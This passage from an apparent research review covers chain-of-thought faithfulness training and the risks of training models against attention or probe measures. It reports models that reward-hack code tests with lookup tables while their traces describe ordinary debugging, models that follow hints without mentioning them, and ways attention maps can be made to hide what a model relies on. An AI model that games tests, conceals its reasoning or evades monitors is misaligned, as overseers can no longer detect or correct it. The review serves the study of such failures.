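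The entropy and gradient measures ranked the two models in the expected order. The masking measure of necessity reversed that order, and the difference was statistically significant. Jia and colleagues conclude that the masking measure is biased but don't identify the cause. One possible cause is that the trace repeats a hint that is also in the prompt. Blocking the trace would then change little, because the answer tokens can still attend to the hint in the prompt.

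The masking measure of completeness was also unreliable when a model was nearly certain of its answer, which is common after reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on gradients. But the validation compared only two models, so a useless measure would have a 50% chance of ranking them correctly. The gradient shares also depend on trace length, as Liu and colleagues' shares do, so a model that writes longer traces can appear to depend on them more just because they contain more tokens.

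### Four changes to the update

Jia and colleagues tested four training methods that change only how the model is updated. The model still generates its responses normally and receives the usual rewards and advantages.

An **update mask** stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt when the model processes its response again to compute the update. Training then favors parameters that work when information from the prompt can reach the answer only through the reasoning trace. The drawback is that the update doesn't match generation, because the model wrote the response with full attention.

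**Gradient mask.** This method keeps normal attention during the update, so the model's probabilities don't change, but it blocks the gradient on the scores from answer tokens to prompt tokens:

$$\tilde{z}_{ij} = \text{sg}(z_{ij}) \quad \text{for answer token } i \text{ and prompt token } j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the attention score, and sg (stop-gradient) treats it as a constant. The update can't directly strengthen these connections.

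**CoT Gradient** also leaves the model's output unchanged, but it lets only computations at the positions of reasoning tokens change the parameters. The loss on the answer still affects training because its gradient flows back to those positions. However, an answer token's query is computed at its own position, so training can't directly improve how answer tokens attend to the prompt. This shortcut may still change as a side effect, because every position uses the same parameters.

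**FACT (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training).** This method disturbs the prompt's internal vectors during the update. It first finds the direction that would raise the loss, then shifts the vectors by a small fixed amount in that direction:

$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})$$

The model learns from its response while the prompt's vectors carry this disturbance, which makes relying on them directly less rewarding.

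### Hints in arithmetic problems

Jia and colleagues first trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on arithmetic problems that came with a hint about the answer. The hint was right 75% of the time, so a model could score 75% just by copying it. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy to about that level. During training, the model followed wrong hints increasingly often, and its reasoning traces seldom mentioned them.

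All four methods made the hint's number appear in the trace much more often. That count is a rough guide, because a trace that works out the sum will also contain the number whenever the hint is right. Jia and colleagues therefore also changed the hint's value, either in the prompt or where it appeared in the trace, and compared the two effects on the answer:

$$\frac{|\text{KL}_{\text{trace}}| - |\text{KL}_{\text{prompt}}|}{|\text{KL}_{\text{trace}}| + |\text{KL}_{\text{prompt}}|}$$

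If changing the trace shifts the answer's probabilities by 0.3 and changing the prompt shifts them by 0.1, the result is 0.5. With ordinary training, this figure became more and more negative, so the model was taking the hint from the prompt. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, it stayed near or above zero. FACT improved on ordinary training less consistently.

CoT Gradient was also much more accurate than the other methods when the hint was wrong. It was the only method that clearly made the model less dependent on hints as well as more open about them. (The paper presents these results as charts, without exact values.)

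### Cheating on code tests

In the second experiment, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma had to repair faulty programs. The prompt showed a set of tests, and the reward depended only on passing them. A model could cheat by writing a lookup table of the visible test inputs and their expected outputs instead of repairing the program. This kind of cheating is called reward hacking.

None of the methods prevented it. The model soon passed the visible tests almost every time, but its pass rate on hidden tests leveled off at about 32% and lookup tables became more common. After ordinary training, the model's traces almost never revealed the lookup table and described ordinary debugging instead.

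Gradient masking failed in the same way, possibly because of softmax, though Jia and colleagues did not test this explanation. Even when the prompt's scores are held constant and receive no gradient, training can lower the scores of reasoning tokens. This raises the attention weights on the prompt and can therefore strengthen the shortcut.

With CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, the model usually wrote the lookup table in its trace before repeating it in its answer. It did so most consistently with CoT Gradient. The pattern was the same when a language model judged whether the traces revealed the cheating, and results were similar for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma.

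However, the traces did not explicitly describe the cheating. In the printed example, the model trained with CoT Gradient lists some inputs that the program fails to handle, then writes "Here is a corrected version" followed by the table. A monitor can catch the cheating by reading the code, even though the model doesn't explain what it is doing.

The methods may work by training the model to write a draft of the answer in the trace, which is the simplest way to make the trace determine the answer. The model would then copy the draft, much as models in Liu's copying experiments repeated the last number they had written. A draft would improve all three properties, but it would show only what the model is about to do. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues avoid part of this problem by deleting the answer from the trace before they measure sufficiency.

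### Hints the model had never encountered in training

In the third experiment, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 math problems, without hints. They then added wrong hints to 1,000 other problems. The model trained with CoT Gradient was as accurate as the model trained the ordinary way when there was no hint, and the two models followed wrong hints about equally often.

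The ordinary model acknowledged the hints less and less as training went on. With CoT Gradient, the rate of explicit acknowledgment held steady, and about 90% of the traces that followed a hint reflected it at least implicitly. The effect therefore carried over to a kind of manipulation absent from training, at least for one model and one kind of hint.

Jia and colleagues could not run the two masking methods at this scale because both need the full matrix of attention weights, which grows with the square of the text's length. A prompt and response could reach 11,024 tokens in this experiment, compared with 2,816 in code repair, so the matrix would be about 15 times as large. CoT Gradient and FACT work with fast kernels, and their overhead grows only in proportion to length.

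### Blocking the prompt when the model answers

With the update mask, answer tokens can attend to the prompt again after training. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the block in place when the model is in use. The model reasons normally, but its answer tokens can't attend to the question. In multiple-choice tasks, they can still attend to the answer options.

CASE also trains the model to follow the trace. Some examples pair a question with a trace that supports a different answer, some add a misleading cue to the question, and some leave the question out. In all three kinds of example, the model learns to give the answer the trace supports.

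The table shows the two parts separately for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The faithfulness score combines four tests, one of which replaces the trace with dots and checks whether the answer changes.

| Version | Accuracy | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 0.165 |
| Training only | 94.6% | 0.217 |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 0.627 |
| Both | 94.4% | 0.646 |

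Nearly all the gain in faithfulness came from the mask, partly because of how the tests work. When answer tokens can't attend to the question, replacing the trace with dots removes most of the information available to them, so the answer is likely to change. Accuracy hardly fell, which is the more informative result.

Some information can still bypass the written trace despite the mask because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the reasoning tokens' keys and values can hold information about the question. They found that accuracy was lower when they deleted the question and had the model read the trace afresh, which suggests that the answer uses some of this hidden information. Jia and colleagues' update mask has the same limitation.

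### Rewards that need no attention weights

Researchers can also measure how much the answer depends on the trace by editing the trace's text, then reward that dependence. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added their CIR score to the reward and found that this raised both CIR and sufficiency without lowering accuracy. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that such rewards are easy to exploit. If the reward depends on how much the answer changes when the trace is cut short, a model can earn it by writing a trace so uninformative that the answer is unstable.

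Their method, CRoS, shuffles the lines of the trace instead, so each step keeps its content but the order of the argument is lost. The score is the resulting fall in the log-probability of the original answer:

$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\tilde{s}_j)$$

Here $\ell(s)$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens given the question and the original trace, and $\tilde{s}_j$ is one of $M = 2$ shuffled versions. CRoS ranks the correct responses to each question by this score and adds a bonus between −0.3 and +0.3 to each one's reward of 1 for being correct. With five correct responses, the bonuses are −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. A final answer copied from one line of the trace should get a low bonus, because shuffling leaves that line intact.

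Yu, Chen and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on two kinds of puzzle with different rewards. The accuracy figures are for five other kinds.

| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens per trace | Hints acknowledged | Sycophancy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.0% | 1,331 | 20.2% | 0.106 |
| Correct answers only | 41.8% | 1,890 | 18.8% | 0.139 |
| With CIR | 34.2% | 316 | 10.7% | 0.191 |
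| With a reward for following inserted mistakes | 43.0% | 754 | 16.1% | 0.159 |
| With CRoS | 46.8% | 1,762 | 34.0% | 0.218 |

The CIR model wrote very short traces, and only 30% of them explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% for CRoS. The model rewarded for following inserted mistakes corrected itself less often. One would expect these side effects from the two rewards. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues had reported more specific reasoning after training with CIR, but they used different models and tasks.

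CRoS's lead in accuracy is less certain than it looks in the table. When the researchers increased the test from 100 to 500 questions per puzzle type, its advantage over the outcome reward shrank from 5.0 percentage points to 1.3. The advantage averaged 1.7 points over five levels of difficulty.

They also argue that CRoS isolates the trace's causal role better than the other scores, because inserting a sentence that gives away the answer affects CRoS less. Depending on where they put the sentence, CRoS varied only from 0.07 to 0.12, while the score based on inserted mistakes varied from 0.36 to 0.54. But the scores have different scales, and CRoS rose by about 70% while the other score rose by 50%, so this comparison doesn't favor CRoS.

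Another limitation is that a frozen copy of the original model computes the CRoS score. The score therefore measures how much that copy relies on the order of the steps, but the model being trained may use its trace differently.

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) also rely on other models. They cut a reasoning trace off partway and reward it if three "listener" models continue it to the same answer. For Qwen3-14B, this reward alone raised hint acknowledgment by 4.1 percentage points but lowered accuracy by 3.2. Rewarding only correct answers had the opposite effect. They got modest gains in both by training for faithfulness first, then fine-tuning on the correct answers while excluding the reasoning tokens from the loss.

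A model that depends more on its trace can also become easier to mislead. CRoS produced the highest sycophancy score in the table and made the model less likely to decline questions it couldn't answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that once such a model writes an answer in its trace, it tends to repeat that answer in its response.

The CRoS model acknowledged a larger share of the hints that changed its answers, but the number of hints that changed an answer without being acknowledged probably rose too. If the sycophancy score is roughly the share of questions on which a hint changed a model's answer, unacknowledged hints changed the CRoS model's answers on about 14% of questions (0.218 × 0.66), compared with about 11% for the model trained only on correct answers and 8% for the original model.

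## Whether attention still explains a model trained on it

A loss or reward on attention adjusts the attention weights directly, not just through their effect on the output. The weights can therefore change without any change in how much the tokens influence the answer, and anyone who later uses an attention map to check the model is relying on those adjusted weights.

### Less attention, same output

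Suppose a head attends equally to a hint in the prompt and to a calculation in the reasoning trace, and developers penalize attention to the hint. Training can satisfy the penalty without reducing the head's use of the hint. For example, the hint's attention weight can fall tenfold while its value vector grows tenfold, with the freed weight going to a token whose value vector is zero, such as an idealized attention sink.

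| Token | Weight before | Value vector before | Weight after | Value vector after | Weighted vector, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 0.50 | (2, 0) | 0.05 | (20, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Calculation | 0.50 | (0, 2) | 0.50 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Line break | About 0 | (0, 0) | 0.45 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The head's output is (1, 1) both times. For any factor $c$ greater than 1,

$$\frac{\alpha_h}{c}\,(c\,v_h) + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{c}\Big)\alpha_h \cdot 0 + \sum_{j \neq h} \alpha_j v_j = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

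where $h$ is the hint. The loss on the model's answer stays the same, and only the penalty falls.

A heat map would now show the hint with 5% of the attention and the calculation with 50%. Their contribution weights are still 50% each, because those weights include the value vectors. The "effective attention" of *On Identifiability in Transformers* would not reveal the change. It removes the line break's 45%, which has no effect on the output, but leaves the hint at 5% and the calculation at 50%.

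If training can change the value vectors as well as the attention weights, this argument works with just three tokens, whereas the earlier argument that many sets of weights give the same output needs a long text.

The reverse can happen when developers reward attention to the reasoning. Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its attention on a sink, 0.2 on the prompt and 0.1 on a comma in the trace, and both the sink and the comma have value vectors close to zero. If training moves 0.6 from the sink to the comma, the comma becomes the new sink. Attention to the reasoning rises from 10% to 70%, but the head's output hardly changes.

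### What limits rescaling in a real model

A model can't set each value vector separately. It computes all of a head's value vectors with one matrix, $v_j = W_V x_j$, where $x_j$ is the token's vector. To lengthen only the hint's value vector, training needs a direction $u$ that picks out the hint, so that $u \cdot x_h = 1$ and $u \cdot x_j = 0$ for every other token. The new matrix could then be

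$$W_V' = W_V + 9\,(W_V x_h)\,u^{\top}$$

which multiplies the hint's value vector by 10 and leaves the others unchanged. In a single text, such a direction exists unless the hint's vector is a weighted sum of the other tokens' vectors.

But the same matrix has to work for every text. Because it is linear, it amplifies a feature in every token that has it. If the hint and the calculation both store the number 24 along the same directions, the matrix can't make the hint's 24 ten times longer without doing the same to the calculation's. Rescaling should therefore be easier for words with a distinctive feature, such as gendered pronouns, than for a number that appears in several places.

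Earlier layers could help by storing the hint's content along separate directions, but that would change what every other head gets from the hint, so the rest of the model would have to adapt. Making the hint's whole vector longer wouldn't work in most transformers, because they normalize each token's vector before the attention layer. In grouped-query attention, the hint's weight would also have to fall tenfold in every head that shares the hint's value vector.

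The queries and keys impose a limit too. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* shows that the length of the keys restricts which sets of scores a head can produce. A text of 1,000 tokens has up to a million scores, and 64-entry keys can't produce every combination of them. Rescaling requires only a small change at the hint itself, whose score has to fall by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) wherever a token attends to it. It is harder to make the sink take up exactly the freed weight at every position.

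These limits make an exact swap across all texts unlikely, but any partial swap lowers the total training loss if it reduces the penalty by more than it raises the loss on the answer.

### Other heads and later tokens

The value vectors don't have to change if the information can take another route. When the loss covers only one layer or an average over heads, a head it doesn't constrain can carry the information that the others no longer carry.

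Later tokens can also supply the information. In the trace for the problem about Siobhan's jewels, the model calculates that Aaron has 25 and then writes "25 − 2". If a penalty stops the answer tokens from attending to the first 25, they can still attend to the second. An early layer may also have copied the number into the vector of a nearby period, where the text doesn't show it. The attention map then shows a large weight on punctuation and a small one on the number that determined the answer.

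In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models whose attention avoided certain words while their predictions still depended on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained alternative models that made similar predictions with very different attention. Attention can also fail to show what a prediction depends on when no one intends to deceive. Herrewijnen and colleagues trained BERT models to attend to human rationales, but their predictions still followed misleading punctuation whenever it was present.

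Nguyen and colleagues see an advantage if a model can keep its prediction while its attention map changes, because developers can then choose a map that users find plausible. For an auditor, this is a problem, because a map trained to look sensible will look sensible whether or not the model uses the words it highlights.

### An attention measure near its maximum

*Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the most direct test of an attention measure as a training target. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to maximize a measure of divergence between attention patterns that was supposed to track in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt.

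The measure rose to within 0.5% of its theoretical maximum, but the model's score stayed near zero on a behavioral test of whether matching examples helped it answer questions. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 37.1% to 27.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model had learned to direct sharply separated attention to tokens with little meaning, like the comma above.

These results cover one model and one attention measure, and most of the comparison runs used only one random seed. The researchers still consider attention measures informative for models not trained on them, and recommend pairing the measures with a behavioral test when they are used as training targets.

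Training a model's attention doesn't always stop it from explaining the model's predictions. *CAMAL* (2026) trained models to attend to the regions of an image inside a segmentation mask, which outlines the relevant object. Attention became more faithful and better aligned with the masks, while accuracy improved or stayed about the same. One likely reason is that the object in the mask usually determines the correct label, so using it helps with both the task and the attention loss.

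Human rationales are a less dependable target. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), training attention toward them raised the average score on 6 of 14 tasks for BERT and GPT-Neo, 7 for Pythia and 8 for ModernBERT. That is about what we would expect if the training were equally likely to help or hurt.

### The dispute over training on interpretability measures

AI safety researchers disagree about whether developers should train on measures of a model's internals. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that they should train only on a model's final output. He warns that if they also train on the technique they use to detect misbehavior, the model learns to defeat it, and they lose the technique when they most need it. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2022, saying that penalizing the thoughts a detector flags produces some better thoughts,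 but also some bad ones that are harder to detect.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, defends research on such training in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). All training optimizes an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason why a stand-in based on internals should be worse than one based on behavior. Some goals, such as having a model do something for the right reason, may also be easier to specify using internals. Because training tends to find the easiest solution, a measure can work without being impossible to evade, as long as evading it is harder than learning the desired behavior.

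One commenter replied that the main concern is keeping a detector in reserve. Developers who train on behavior can still check the reasoning trace, and then the internals. If they train on the internals and the bad behavior disappears, they may only have hidden it from their last check. Nanda answered that interpretability includes more than one technique, so one detector may fail while others still work. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) argues that the danger comes from training on every reliable detection method at once.

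Experiments with probes support parts of both arguments. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers penalized internal vectors that a probe classified as harmful or dishonest. When they kept the harmfulness probe fixed, its loss fell to zero, but the models still complied with harmful requests. When they kept updating the probes, harmful compliance fell, and in a separate experiment the honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75.

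Nanda had worried that regularly retrained probes would push models toward representations that no probe could read. That didn't happen here. After training, new linear probes detected harmfulness with a score of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the main test used the same kind of examples that the probes were fitted on. The models also rarely refused harmful requests outright, and many of their harmless responses were garbled.

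Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, found a case in which training on outputs harmed detection more than training with a probe did. They trained a small Gemma model to prefer less toxic responses, selected by either a probe or a text classifier. Newly trained probes then scored 0.93 after training with one probe, 0.99 with ten, and 0.77 with the text classifier. But the original model had written all the responses beforehand, so training could not reward changes to the model's internal vectors that would fool the probe. The results also come from a single run.

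### Which side attention is on

A model trained on its attention weights can meet the target unusually easily without changing in the intended way. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning Systems Will Probably Look Like "Training on Interp"* (2026) explains that simple probe penalties fail because training can rotate a single direction much faster than it can rebuild a large circuit. An attention score is one dot product, so training can shift it about as easily. Researchers also cannot refit attention weights after training, as they can with a probe.

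The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests asking whether the training signal can directly change what is being measured (*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, 2026). A loss on attention can, because its gradient goes straight to the queries and keys. The credit schemes that only use attention to scale the advantage put much less pressure on attention, since they don't reward high or low attention as such.

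Developers can also compute the measure on a frozen copy of the model. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire describes doing this with a hallucination probe. It reports that the probe still worked on the trained model, but acknowledges that naive training against probes fails. If a frozen copy computed the attention weights, the model being trained could not earn a reward by changing its own queries, keys or value vectors. It could still learn to write text that attracts the copy's attention, and the weights would describe how the copy processes that text.

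How robust attention is as an explanation also depends on whether the task loss and the attention loss reward the same behavior. If a model solves problems better when it uses the conditions that a teacher attends to, using them is the easiest way to lower both losses. The losses conflict when an unwanted clue helps the model answer, because the task loss rewards the model for continuing to use the clue, while the attention loss only requires the clue's attention weight to fall. Low attention is therefore least convincing as evidence that a model ignores a useful clue when developers have penalized attention to that clue, which is also when an auditor would most want to rely on it.

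### Tests to run before and after training

Attention maps cannot establish whether training changed the model's reliance on a token, so the evidence has to come from interventions that were not part of the training. These interventions differ in which of the routes described above they can detect.

| How influence continues despite low attention | Contribution weights in every layer | Blocking the answer tokens' attention to the word, in every head | Altering the word and running the model again |
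|---|---|---|---|
| A longer value vector | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Other heads | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Later tokens that hold the information | Missed | Missed | Detected |

Altering the word is the broadest test because the model recomputes every later token from the changed text. For a reasoning token, researchers must also let the model rewrite what follows, or a copy of the original number may remain in the trace. Any of the tests can give a wrong result, since a model can get the same answer from another source or react to the disturbance itself.

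Blocking attention can also mislead when comparing a model before and after training. In the rescaled head above, blocking the hint before training moves all the weight to the calculation and changes the output from (1, 1) to (0, 2). After training, the line break takes nearly half of the remaining weight, so the output becomes about (0, 1.05). The hint's effect seems to have shrunk, although its contribution is the same. Setting the hint's value vector to zero instead gives (0, 1) both times.

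Comparing a model before and after training requires giving both versions the same texts, because reinforcement learning changes what a model writes, and its attention may differ only because the trace does. Researchers can first run both versions on fixed traces, then repeat the tests on the traces each version writes. If attention to the reasoning has doubled but altering the reasoning affects the answer no more than before, training has increased the attention without making the answer rely more on the reasoning.

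A third model, trained in the same way but without the attention term, would show which changes come from ordinary training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which tested four interpretability techniques on 61 models with deliberately trained quirks, gives a reason to include one. The techniques generally had limited success and often depended on having a reference model for comparison. How well they worked also depended strongly on the training objective and data, even between models whose quirks were equally strong.

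Goodfire proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing, but warns that tools with shared assumptions may fail together. Contribution weights, for example, include the attention weight as a factor, so they are only partly independent of it. Researchers can refit AT2's coefficients to new ablations after training, much as they can refit a probe, but each coefficient still applies to a whole head, so it can't correct for one token's longer value vector.

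The same separation applies when the reward comes from an intervention. AtManRL's reward depends on what happens to the answer when attention to the trace changes, so a fair test of its models would use a different method, such as resampling the trace. Developers also have to avoid using the test to choose training settings or the final checkpoint, because that optimizes for the test too. They can also train on a measure by accident, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns.
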